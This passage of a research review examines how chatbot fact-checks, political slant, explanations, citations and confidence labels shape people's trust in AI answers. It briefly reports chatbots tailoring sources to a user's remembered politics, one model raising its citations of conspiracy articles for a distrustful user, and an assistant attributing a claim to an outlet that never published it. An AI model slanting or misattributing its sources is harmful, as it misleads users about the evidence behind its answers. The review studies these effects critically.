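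The studies' different methods may partly explain their different results. The ChatGPT study used a yes-or-no question, which misses anyone who becomes more doubtful without changing their answer. It also compared separate groups of people, while He and colleagues questioned each person before and after showing them the chatbot's verdict.

### Who chose which bot, and when politics mattered

In study 2, 88.8% of liberals picked the left bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right one. This split resembles the party preferences for Perplexity and Grok on X. Among moderates, 75.4% chose the left bot. More than a third of conservatives chose the left bot too, so people did not choose on shared political leaning alone.

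The right-leaning bot was somewhat less accurate, so conservatives who picked the bot that matched their politics received slightly worse fact-checks. The difference in accuracy came from the outlets each bot could use, so it is weak evidence about conservatives' judgement.

Whether the bot's politics matched the participant's made little difference to trust. In study 1, trust in true headlines rose more when the politics matched, but the researchers called the effect negligible. Its size was 0.11 on a measure where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means no overlap. For false headlines in that study, a mismatch did not matter.

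One narrow exception involved true headlines that were politically distant from the reader. The researchers placed participants, bots and headlines on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, using each participant's own view of where the bot stood. Someone who is slightly liberal and sees the bot as moderate is one step away from it. In their statistical model for true headlines in study 1, each further step between person and bot changed the trust gain by

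0.099 − 0.051 × (distance between person and headline).

When a headline matched readers' own politics, they trusted a bot slightly more if its politics were further from their own. This effect disappeared when the headline was about two steps from the reader's politics. When the headline was four steps away, each further step between the reader and the bot lowered trust by about 0.1 points.

A conservative reading a true story that is good for Democrats, for example, would gain less trust from a bot that seemed far to the left than from one that seemed only moderately distant. When the researchers sorted the data into groups, this was the only significant difference. Bots that seemed closest to the reader did not do significantly better than distant ones, even on distant headlines, so the effect doesn't look like simple party loyalty. Confirmation from a bot that seems fairly neutral may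 carry more weight when the news is unwelcome.

Study 2 did not show the same pattern, probably because most people had picked a bot close to their own views. He et al. do report that trust in false headlines fell less when the story suited the reader's politics. But the coefficient they give (0.157 per step of distance) has the opposite sign, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

Liberals and conservatives also differed slightly in study 2. Both groups trusted true stories from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally before using the bot, but after it correctly rated the stories true, conservatives trusted the stories less than liberals did. The researchers suggest that conservatives' distrust of sites such as Snopes, which both bots had to cite, may have contributed.

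*How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* found a clearer role for political agreement. In its three experiments with 513 people, participants accepted and relied on AI more when they saw its biased content as matching their own politics. That study measured willingness to use an AI, while He and colleagues measured belief in a particular headline after a conversation, so people may prefer a chatbot that shares their politics and still accept a correction from one that doesn't.

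Commercial chatbots can also acquire a slant without a menu. Many keep notes about a user from earlier conversations, and Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how these notes affect which sources the chatbots cite. Six GPT-6 and Claude models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using the same ten search results for each question. A note that the user liked a particular outlet made that outlet 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources. A note that the user was a Republican moved the sources to the right, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A note that the user was a Democrat had no significant effect, perhaps because the models' sources already leaned left.

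The most worrying note in Hagar's experiment described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election. It raised the share of answers citing an article that contained misinformation or a conspiracy theory by 6.3 percentage points on average. The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5's share rose from 24% to 54%, while the OpenAI models never cited such an article. A model can cite an article to rebut it, and Hagar didn't measure the accuracy of the answers or anyone's trust in them. Still, someone whose chatbot remembers their politics may not realize they are using a slanted bot, unlike the participants in study 2, who chose one knowingly.

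### What the experiment could not separate

Each participant in He and colleagues' studies received a verdict, an explanation, named sources, a visible search and a conversation together. The total effect on trust was large, but the design can't show how much each part contributed. The effect might have been just as large if participants had read only the word "false". The badges might also have reassured participants even if they never looked at a source, a possibility that studies of reference links test more directly.

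Comparing the two bots also doesn't isolate the effect of their sources, because the bots presented different personas and different outlets gave them different material for their explanations. To test the source badges alone, researchers would have to show everyone the same verdict and text and change only the outlet names.

The slant may also have been too mild to provoke much distrust. Both bots cited the same kinds of fact-checkers and usually reached the same correct verdict. Most participants could tell which way their bot leaned, but when they rated how far its politics were from their own, the ratings for matching and opposing bots overlapped considerably. The weak effect of politics therefore applies to moderately slanted chatbots that are mostly right, and may not hold for a bot whose politics change its answers.

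In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 that showed no source badges. Democrats who talked to the conservative bot moved towards conservative positions, and Republicans who talked to the liberal bot became less supportive of a conservative policy. About half of the people with a biased bot recognised the bias, and they were influenced about as much as those who did not, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Slanted text can evidently change people's opinions without naming partisan outlets. Because the topics were matters of opinion, the study could not measure whether anyone's judgement improved.

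A chatbot's reputation also matters, separately from what it says. In *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities*, people read a warning about possible AI bias before a short conversation with ChatGPT about a misconception. The paper reports that the warnings made both Democrats and Republicans see more bias against their own party. Ratings of ChatGPT's persuasiveness fell by a modest 0.31 standard deviations. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could see their bot's slant but received no warning that it might be working against them.

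People may also treat an AI's verdict differently from information about an outlet's politics. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people political headlines with either ChatGPT's assessment of their accuracy, a political bias rating from the news service GroundNews, or no label. The GroundNews ratings raised belief when the headline suited the reader's politics and had much less effect when it did not. ChatGPT's assessments had a more even effect, though readers' politics still influenced how strongly they responded. If the same holds in a conversation, a clear verdict could influence readers more than the names on the badges. But the two labels contained different information, since a bias rating does not measure whether a story is true.

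A better design would vary the bot's politics and its message independently. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) did this for political discussion, using chatbots from the participant's own party or the other one that either agreed or disagreed with the participant. People often failed to notice when a bot from their own party disagreed with them, possibly because it was so polite. For fact-checking, the equivalent would be a left-wing and a right-wing bot that give the same correct and incorrect verdicts, alongside a neutral bot. The neutral bot is needed because supposedly neutral answers can also move people. Fisher and colleagues' neutral bot, for example, shifted both parties towards the liberal side on some topics.

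He and colleagues also had no comparison group to measure the effect of reconsidering. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of its size. In that experiment, 1,265 participants rated political statements on a five-point scale, read other people's views and rated the statements again. Those who also read a reply from an accurate bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth, and those who read only other people's views moved 0.10. (One table in the paper swaps these two figures, but the text and charts agree.) So more than a quarter of the improvement occurred without the bot, although some of that may have come from reading other people's views.

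A shift of 0.10 would be a small part of the nearly one-point changes in He and colleagues' studies. Rethinking also cannot easily explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell by as much after another. The losses from wrong verdicts are the best evidence that the bots, rather than rethinking, changed people's ratings, because careful rethinking should have moved people towards the truth. But participants may have given the ratings they thought were expected, and they gave their second rating too soon to show whether the change would last.

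## Fact-check labels from an AI or a human, with and without reasons

The chatbots in He and colleagues' studies gave people a verdict, reasons and sources together. Experiments with labels on posts can separate the effect of who people think did the checking from the effect of seeing reasons. Liao and colleagues varied both in a preregistered experiment. Using an application called FactDeck, they showed 291 participants six headlines of varying credibility as posts on a simulated social network. Some participants saw labels from an AI system, and others saw labels from human fact-checkers. Within each group, the "false" labels either cited information that contradicted the post, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no reason.

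People trusted the AI and human checkers about equally. They preferred some explanation to none, and they understood the checker better when it cited contradicting information than when it flagged wording. These findings do not show whether the labels helped anyone tell true headlines from false ones.

FactDeck's finding of equal trust makes a large general preference for AI or human checkers unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. With about 145 people under each type of label, an experiment would miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, usually considered small, about six times in ten.

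### Do opposing views of machines cancel out?

Liao and colleagues explain the equal trust by the positive and negative machine heuristics, which are favourable and unfavourable beliefs about machines. An AI label could bring both to mind. In an invented example, the label strengthens the favourable belief by 0.5 points, and each point of that belief adds 0.4 points of trust, for a gain of 0.2. It also strengthens the unfavourable belief by 0.4 points, and each point removes 0.5 points of trust, for a loss of 0.2. The two effects cancel, so people trust the AI as much as a human checker.

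The link between trust and the two beliefs supports part of this explanation. But people would also trust the two checkers equally if the label changed neither belief. The explanation holds only if the AI label strengthens both beliefs more than the human label does, and the two effects on trust roughly cancel out.

The researchers also randomly assigned the labels, but not participants' beliefs about the checkers. Someone who trusts a checker for another reason, such as agreeing with its verdict, may describe it as objective. The belief would then predict trust without causing it. A stronger test would try to change one belief in randomly chosen participants, for example by telling them about an AI's good record at weighing evidence, and see whether their trust rose.

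*Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) indirectly tests whether favourable beliefs about machines raise trust in AI fact-checkers. In its experiment with 526 people, the posts came from political influencers and the fact-checks from either an AI or humans. If favourable beliefs raise trust, people who hold them strongly should respond better to the AI label, but they did not. This result does not support the idea that favourable and unfavourable beliefs about machines offset each other, though that could still be true if the same people also held strong unfavourable beliefs.

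FactDeck's most useful result may be that labels citing contradicting information were easier to understand but more often triggered the belief that machines lack human judgement. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, participants tended to trust AI more for spotting red flags in a post and humans more for piecing evidence together. Each combination of checker and reason had only about 48 people, so this pattern needs to be replicated in a larger sample.

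If this finding holds, people trust AI most when its reasons are about a claim's wording. Wording is a poorer guide to truth than evidence, because a true claim can use emotional language and a false one can sound neutral. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the study's researchers, argues that AI can be much better than people at sifting evidence from many sources, despite what people think.

### AI and human labels in other experiments

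Equal trust on average can hide differences between groups. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large online experiments in the US and UK during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. AI fact-checkers generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about the same to both and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation. A sample with more conservatives would therefore show a smaller average advantage for AI. Most people had never used a chatbot then, so public reactions to AI labels may have changed since.

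People may also follow AI labels more often without judging any better. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) compared labels from different kinds of fact-checker in messaging apps. People's accuracy was similar whichever checker they saw, but they complied most with the AI's labels. According to the paper, wrong labels may therefore mislead people more easily when they come from an AI than when they come from another checker.

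Explaining how a fact-check was done may reduce political disagreement about the fact-checker's credibility. In *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism*, information about the process narrowed the gap between partisans' credibility ratings. This is an improvement only if the fact-checker deserves the ratings both sides now give it.

### What reasons add to a label

*XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023), by Lim and Perrault, tested explanations from an automated fact-checker with 180 people, before chatbots became common fact-checking tools. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI, methods that give reasons for an AI's output.) Lim and Perrault describe the benefits as modest and conclude that no single explanation suits everyone. In written comments, 23 participants called the fact-checker untrustworthy, 14 had difficulty understanding it and nine found it inaccurate.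 One person said it "created more doubts for me" when its rating fell between true and false. Such doubt may be appropriate when the evidence is mixed, so a complaint about an explanation does not always mean that the explanation failed.

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) measured usefulness, trust and accuracy separately in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. They recruited 406 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and 27 journalists. Each participant judged eight news items, then judged them again after seeing truthfulness ratings from a simulated AI. The ratings were right for six items and deliberately wrong for two, with one true story rated false and one false story rated true.

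One group saw only the rating. A second also saw a readability score and highlights on emotional language and claims worth checking. A third saw the rating with a short written explanation based on the work of human fact-checkers, so it was probably better than an automated system's explanation would have been.

Both kinds of explanation made the system seem more useful to crowdworkers and journalists, and both raised crowdworkers' trust. Journalists' trust also rose, but the increase was statistically significant only in the final questionnaire, not in the ratings they gave after each item.

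Accuracy rose from 73% to 82% among crowdworkers after they saw the AI's rating, and from 88% to 89% among journalists. The AI helped crowdworkers, but these figures combine all three versions of the system, including the one without explanations, so they don't show whether the explanations helped.

The paper argues that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level. Its evidence is that the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly with written explanations, but only ten journalists used that version. The difference was not significant without explanations either, though it came close (p = 0.06). Comparing crowdworkers directly, with and without written explanations, would be much more informative.

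A later paper, *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), concludes more cautiously that explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve performance. Typical accuracy was higher with written explanations, but results varied more from person to person. The two papers report the same exclusions and several identical test statistics, so they almost certainly describe one experiment and should not count as independent confirmation.

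Some participants still wanted reasons. When asked what else would help, 20.3% of those who had seen only a rating requested an explanation of it, compared with 10.0% of those who had seen highlights and 8.3% of those who had read a written explanation. This is good evidence that people want explanations, but an explanation they want may not improve their judgement.

Participants followed the two wrong ratings less than the right ones, so they were not accepting every rating. But the wrong ratings still made their judgements of those two stories less accurate, which is some evidence of over-reliance. The researchers chose one clearly true and one clearly false story for this test, which should have made the AI's mistakes easier to notice. People might accept more mistakes about ambiguous stories.

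Schmitt and colleagues measured how closely people followed the AI by what share of the distance to its rating they moved. Anyone who already agreed with the AI and didn't change their rating got the maximum score, so the measure mixes reliance with prior agreement.

The paper attributes blind trust among crowdworkers to written explanations in particular. But its main analysis of blind trust compares correct ratings with incorrect ones and crowdworkers with journalists, and neither comparison isolates the effect of the written explanations.

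### Reasons about content and reasons about context

An AI can also explain a verdict by describing who posted a claim and how it spread. Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Just Warnings*, compared these contextual reasons with reasons about the post's content. They showed each of 537 US participants one health post and an assessment from a fictional AI assistant. In the content-based version, participants read that the system had considered scientific databases, writing style and emotional language. The context-based version listed the source's reputation, its past activity and signs of popularity such as likes and shares.

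Participants found the content-based version more informative but rated both versions about equally for usefulness and trust. The study was large enough to rule out differences of more than 0.3 standard deviations on those two ratings. This is stronger evidence of equal trust than FactDeck's, although it compares kinds of reason rather than kinds of checker.

The two kinds of reason also did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's opinions of the post, but here the researchers could not rule out a difference of that size. On a scale from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true), opinions moved towards the assistant's advice by an average of 3.36 points when it indicated that a post was false and 1.76 points when it indicated that a post was true. After "false" verdicts, 56% of opinions switched from leaning towards "true" to leaning towards "false", while only 13% made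 the opposite switch after "true" verdicts. People had found the posts believable at first, so "false" verdicts had more room to change their opinions.

All of the advice favored the correct answer, so the experiment could not test over-reliance. It also had no group that saw labels without reasons, so it could not measure the effect of adding them. Half of the participants saw percentages instead of a simple "true" or "false". The percentages led to more nuanced opinions and made people more willing to use such a system.

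*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when two kinds of AI explanation disagree about a claim. GPT-4o wrote one explanation about the claim's language and another about its social context, such as the speaker's job, party and record of accuracy. Each explanation argued that the claim was true or false, but participants saw no overall verdict. The first experiment had 213 participants and used claims about COVID-19. The second had 231 participants, added political claims and showed the two explanations one after the other.

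| Explanations shown | Usefulness, first experiment (1–7) | Correct judgements, first experiment | Correct judgements, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not rated | 58% | 48–56% |
| Language only | 4.4 | 73% | not tested |
| Social context only | 4.6 | 71% | not tested |
| Both, in agreement | 5.7 | 85% | 69–78% |
| Both, in conflict | 4.8 | 61% | 22–35% |

In the first experiment, people rated conflicting explanations as more useful than either explanation alone, yet they judged claims less accurately with them. Some participants in the second experiment said the conflict made them examine the claim more carefully. Others used whichever explanation supported what they already believed. Gong and colleagues did not measure trust, and usefulness ratings are not a good substitute for it.

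When one explanation argues that a claim is true and another argues that it is false, one of them must be wrong, and any final answer agrees with one of the two. In the second experiment, people sided with the wrong explanation 65% to 78% of the time. Confusion alone would have produced a rate near 50%, so something about these particular claims or explanations must have made the wrong side more convincing.

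The benefit of agreement also depends on whether the explanations are right. Before choosing 24 claims for the experiments, the researchers tested GPT-4o on a larger set. Its overall verdict was right for only 44% of claims when the two explanations agreed, compared with 87% when they conflicted, so agreement would have been a poor reason to believe it in that set. These figures fit the overall accuracy of 67% better in this order than swapped, although they look reversed. People could hardly have scored 85% by following explanations that were wrong more than half the time, so the agreeing explanations were probably right more often for the 24 chosen claims.

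One of the paper's examples shows how an explanation based on language can go wrong. The governor of New York correctly said that no city in the state could quarantine itself without state approval. GPT-4o's language explanation criticised the absolute "no" as a possible oversimplification and said the phrasing made it unclear who was responsible for approval. Its social explanation pointed out that the governor should know the state's rules. Neither explanation cited those rules, which would have settled the question.

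The accuracy gains in the first experiment are also puzzling. Participants judged each claim before and after reading the explanations. If all groups started with similar accuracy, at least 27 of every 100 answers must have changed for people with agreeing explanations to beat the control group by 27 percentage points. But the paper reports that people in every group generally kept their first answers and that the groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched. The groups may have started with different accuracy, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

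### Journalists and other readers

In the experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, journalists followed the two wrong ratings less than crowdworkers did. They also reported less trust than crowdworkers when they saw only the rating or the highlights. With written explanations, the difference in trust was not significant. These results are consistent with journalists being harder to mislead, but each version had only seven to ten journalists, so the differences between versions are very uncertain.

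Journalists' higher accuracy without help probably explains much of the difference. Someone who is right 88% of the time has little to gain from an AI that is right 75% of the time, and more reason to reject its mistakes. Journalists who rated their own skills in finding and evaluating information more highly were better at resisting the AI's wrong ratings. However, only 27 journalists were split across three skill levels, so this finding does not establish that training would protect people. Crowdworkers who rated their skills highly were no more accurate before seeing the AI than those who gave themselves low ratings.

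Interviews suggest that professional fact-checkers want explanations partly so that they can check the AI's work. One fact-checker interviewed for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) would trust an AI's output only if the tool could explain how it reached its conclusion. In *Show Me the Work* (2025), fact-checkers said that labels such as "true" and "half-true" are easy to understand but can oversimplify a claim. One doubted that a machine built for prediction could reliably handle truth. These interviews did not test whether explanations would help fact-checkers make fewer mistakes.

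Expertise can also affect how people use AI before they see its verdict. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed 22 people checking articles based on data with both an AI tool and manual tools. AI and data professionals minimized their use of the AI to stay in control of the analysis. Across the whole group, 13 people let the AI start the work but made the decision themselves. Six trusted it more when they could see its reasoning, and 12 trusted it more when results agreed and less when they were inconsistent. The AI matched the researchers' labels 71% of the time, and the participants matched them 76% of the time. At those rates, agreement between a person and the AI is useful evidence if they tend to make different mistakes, but not if the same statistic misleads both.

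Ordinary readers seem to look first at who published an article. When Schmitt and colleagues asked participants how they usually decide whether an article is reliable, about 69% of answers mentioned the source's reputation, while about 16% mentioned checking facts or doing research. Participants' most common request was for more details about the source, including a link to the original article.

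## Reference links and confidence labels on AI answers

Readers who want the original article want to check the AI for themselves. Chatbots and AI search engines commonly attach reference links to their answers, and some designs add a confidence label (a number, word or colour that shows how sure the AI is). Links can help people judge an answer if they open them, and labels can help if they match the AI's real accuracy. Otherwise, these features may only make every answer look better or worse.

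Many people see AI answers without asking for them. Li and Aral ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in seven countries in late 2024. An AI answer appeared for 49% of the queries phrased as questions and 16% of those phrased as statements.

### The same answers with different features

In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI search. Five were about policy debates: gun control, universal healthcare, immigration, civilian oversight of the police, and taxes on the wealthy. The others covered ways to fight inflation, jobs replaced by AI, how often adults need vaccines, and the harms of climate change. Some of these topics attract misinformation, but the participants were not checking rumours.

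Everyone saw the same wording for each answer. One group saw it as plain text from an AI. Another saw it laid out like an ordinary Google result and learned that AI had not written it. The other four groups knew the text came from an AI, and each saw one extra feature: reference links, colours marking how certain the statements were, the percentage of users who had found such answers helpful, or a general note on how Google's system works. Each group had about 800 people.

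Participants rated their trust in each answer, and their willingness to share it with a friend, on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the differences from the plain AI answer.

| Version | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with uncertainty colours | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 |
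| AI answer with a general note | −0.01 | +0.01 |

All of these effects are small. Trust scores typically varied by about 1.2 points from person to person, and the gain from links was less than a tenth of that. By comparison, correct verdicts from the chatbots in He and colleagues' studies changed trust in a headline by nearly one point on a shorter scale.

The paper concludes that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the evidence is weak. The main analysis treats nine ratings from one person as if nine people had given them, which makes chance differences look more convincing than they are. A stricter test in the supplement repeatedly shuffles people among the groups to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the one observed. This happened 27% of the time for the higher trust in traditional search, but only 3% of the time for the effect of links. Links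 therefore probably raised trust, while the AI label may not have lowered it. The label did make people less willing to share the answer.

### Links that led nowhere

Li and Aral also used the group with links to test whether faulty links would lower trust. They gave each person three of seven answers, drawn from the original nine and chosen at random, with one link replaced by a faulty one. In five of the seven answers the faulty link was broken, and in two it opened an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.02 points lower with a faulty link, which was not a significant difference. Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid or invented.

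The test was milder than that conclusion suggests. Only one link in an answer was faulty, so a reader might open another and find a good page. The margin of error also allows for a loss of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what links added. The result is good evidence that people overlook one bad link among several, but an answer with only invented links might do worse.

Few participants seem to have opened the links. People shown links made about 0.3 more clicks per page than those who saw plain AI answers, so they opened at most about one link for every three answers. They clicked most on the first answer, but a faulty link there had no significant effect on their trust in that answer or in the answers overall.

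Two of Google's answers contained errors, which provided an unplanned test of over-reliance. The answer about fighting inflation included policies against deflation (falling prices), such as raising government spending and cutting taxes. Links significantly raised trust in this answer, even though the title of an article it cited, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", should have alerted readers to the error. The vaccine answer gave a much narrower age range for a booster than the article it cited, but links had no significant effect on trust in that answer. These two cases therefore don't establish a pattern.

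### Topics on which links raised trust

Links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics: inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. The effect was not significant for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Misinformation is common on several of these six, so the study offers little direct evidence that links raise trust where fact-checking is most needed.

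Links may still have had an effect on the six topics. With about 800 people per group, a real gain of 0.09 points on a single topic would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time, so three significant results out of nine is roughly what one would expect if links produced that gain on every topic. In a separate test in the supplement, the effect on trust varied significantly between topics (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests), but the effect on sharing did not. The effect of links probably does differ by topic, but the data cannot show which topics are unaffected.

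*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) covered only divisive political questions, such as those on abortion and gun laws. Its analysis included 66 people who described themselves as liberal or conservative. Each read six chatbot answers written from a liberal, moderate or conservative viewpoint, with or without citations. The citations had no significant effect on trust, though a sample of 66 could easily miss a gain as small as the one Li and Aral found. Agreement clearly mattered more than citations on these questions. On a seven-point scale, people rated the chatbot's competence about half a point higher, and its morality close to a full point higher, when the answer was moderate or matched their politics than when it opposed them.

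### How many citations, and whether they fit the answer

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each answer had at most three sentences and zero, one or five citations. Some people received the top Google results for the answer as citations, while others received random web addresses taken from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as small numbers, and hovering over a number showed its address.

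The supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* reports that trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five was not significant, so most of the gain came from the first citation.

The effect of random citations is less clear. In the statistical model, valid citations raise trust by an estimated 0.39 points, and making them random lowers it by 0.27. Random citations are therefore only about 0.13 points better than none, a difference that chance could easily produce. The abstract nevertheless reports that trust rose even when the citations were random.

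People noticing random citations can explain only a small part of the 0.27 gap. They could recognise a random citation only by looking at its address, which they did for just 9.8% of the answers with citations. When they looked at random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, about half a point below the average for all answers with citations. A drop of half a point on a tenth of the answers would lower the overall average by only about 0.05. The rest of the gap must have come from answers whose citations nobody had checked, and may reflect differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got valid ones. If so, the experiment agrees with Li and Aral's finding that bad links do little damage when few people look at them.

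Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Checking meant seeing a citation's web address, and participants didn't necessarily read the page. Doubt may lead people to check, or seeing the address may lower their trust. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose when to check.

People were more likely to check citations when shown five (59 of 101 checked at least once) than when shown one (24 of 96). Some of the difference may be accidental, because the mouse is more likely to pass over a longer row of citation numbers by chance.

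Seeing a random address did not significantly lower people's ratings of the chatbot's later answers. They may have blamed the single answer rather than the system, or not realised that the address was irrelevant.

### Why an unopened link raises trust

The mere presence of links must have raised trust in this experiment, because people checking the citations cannot explain the gain. People checked only a tenth of the answers, so the ratings of those answers would have had to rise by about four points each to account for the whole gain, but checked answers actually received lower ratings.

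Ding and colleagues explain this using the philosopher Annette Baier's description of trust as a willingness to leave someone unmonitored. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't stand over the repair. A citation gives readers a way to monitor the chatbot, which may reassure them even if they never use it.

Trusting a claim because it cites a source works fairly well with human writers. Most writers avoid citing sources that don't support them, because any reader who looks up the source could expose them. A chatbot faces no such personal risk, and it can produce a false web address as easily as a real one.

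A link also suggests that someone else agrees with the answer. Psychologists call this influence social proof, and it can work on a reader who knows nothing about the organisation behind the link. A link may also look like a sign of effort. One chatbot user interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

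Trusting an answer more because it has a link can be reasonable, as long as right answers have links more often than wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and attaches links to 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The chance that an answer with links is right is then

(0.70 × 0.90) ÷ (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.78.

A reader could sensibly trust such answers a little more without opening the links. But if the AI attaches links to every answer, the chance that an answer is correct stays at 70% and the extra trust is undeserved. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company could make links less informative by adding them to every answer.

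People say they check more often than the mouse data suggest. In a survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time. Reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common methods. Both findings can be true, because someone who checks one answer in ten also checks "some of the time". One interviewee admitted skipping the sources when in a rush.

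Opening the sources seems to help people decide when to rely on an AI's answers. Warren and colleagues cite the experiment with the fictional model Theta, in which people who verified the sources made this decision better but still accepted some wrong answers.

### When sources matter, and whose

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested how honest information about sources affects trust. They had crowdworkers compare two AI answers to the same question. The better answer drew on relevant documents, while the weaker one drew either on documents that covered only part of the question or solely on what the model had learned in training. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the pair again with added information about each answer. Depending on the question, this was a list of supporting passages, a link from each statement to its source, or a note on what the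 answer had left out. Answers generated without documents carried a note that they had no traceable origin.

Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw this information and in 165 afterwards. Links attached to individual statements prompted the most switches from the weaker answer to the better one (27), but a list of supporting passages prompted 23, and that difference is too small to mean much.

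Comments from the workers suggest that sources matter most for factual questions. One worker distrusted an answer because nobody could verify its numbers without citations. On matters of taste or opinion, workers often ignored the sources, and one wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". This could help explain why citations had no significant effect in the experiment on divisive political questions. But it doesn't explain why Li and Aral found that links raised trust in answers about police oversight, a contested policy, but not significantly in answers about how often adults need vaccines, a factual question.

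The study had only 21 workers, and six of them supplied 60% of the comparisons. Its measure of success also favoured answers with sources, because the researchers defined a good answer partly by the documents behind it, although an answer without documents can still be true. A worker could have scored well on those questions by always choosing the answer with sources, without knowing anything about the topic. The results show that people respond to honest information about sources, which is useful when answers with good sources also tend to be accurate.

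People also care which outlet an answer cites, but randomised tests of this are hard to find. The nearest evidence is a survey of 1,000 people in the UK by the polling company Ipsos for AOP, a trade body for online publishers. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that more than 90% trusted an AI answer when they completely trusted the source it cited, about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it.

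These differences are far larger than any effect in the experiments on links, but they may greatly overstate the effect of an outlet's name. People who trust a newspaper may differ in other ways from those who distrust it, including how much they trust AI. They may also have already agreed with what the newspaper would say. Publishers also have an interest in the finding because they are negotiating with AI companies over payment for their work.

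AOP's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026), the publishers' page for the survey, warns that people are more likely to accept an answer without clicking when they trust its source. The figures only partly support this. Willingness to stop at the AI's answer was high among people who completely trusted the source (32%), but slightly higher among those who completely distrusted it (35%). Almost half of those who trusted the source said they would click at least one link, while hardly anyone clicked on sources they completely distrusted. A trusted source may therefore encourage people to check an answer as well as to accept it.

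A citation to a respected outlet is a good reason to trust an answer only if the outlet supports what the answer says. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, therefore measure the credibility of the sources separately from whether the sources support the response. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims from topics prone to misinformation, and Perplexity's sources were the most credible. But an assistant can cite a credible outlet for a claim the outlet never published, as Meta AI did in its answer about Ukrainian soldiers. Readers can discover this only by checking the source, which is easier when the evidence appears in the same window as the answer.

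### Colours, user ratings and a general note

A confidence label requires less effort from the reader than a link because there is nothing to open. Li and Aral used colours as confidence labels in their experiment. Green meant that Google had found content similar to a statement, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Li and Aral applied the colours themselves, marking statements with valid references green and claims with conflicting evidence online orange.

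The colours lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, almost twice as much as links raised it. Some answers had both green and orange, and others had only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower in the orange-only answers, even though the warnings were the same. If about half of the answers were of each type, these figures imply that the two-colour version changed trust very little, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that both versions lowered trust.

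Lower trust could be an improvement here, since orange marked claims with real evidence against them. But participants rated whole answers, so it is unclear whether they doubted only the orange statements or became suspicious of everything. They also spent about five seconds less on each page than people who saw plain AI answers, so the colours do not seem to have prompted closer reading. Warren and colleagues describe another experiment, by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson, that looked at right and wrong answers separately. Highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

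Ratings from other users changed trust even though they contained no information about accuracy. Li and Aral made up the percentage of users who had found AI answers on the topic helpful, choosing it at random from either 65–95% or 5–35%. Trust was 0.21 points lower with the low percentages than with the high ones. The average effect of showing ratings looks close to zero only because the effects of high and low ratings roughly cancelled out.

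The general note had no average effect on trust. It described how Google's AI search draws on "high-quality web results" and listed limitations such as bias and misinterpretation. Trust did rise among people who had never used generative AI, and some of this may have been new to them. The same note preceded all nine answers, so it could not help anyone decide which to believe.

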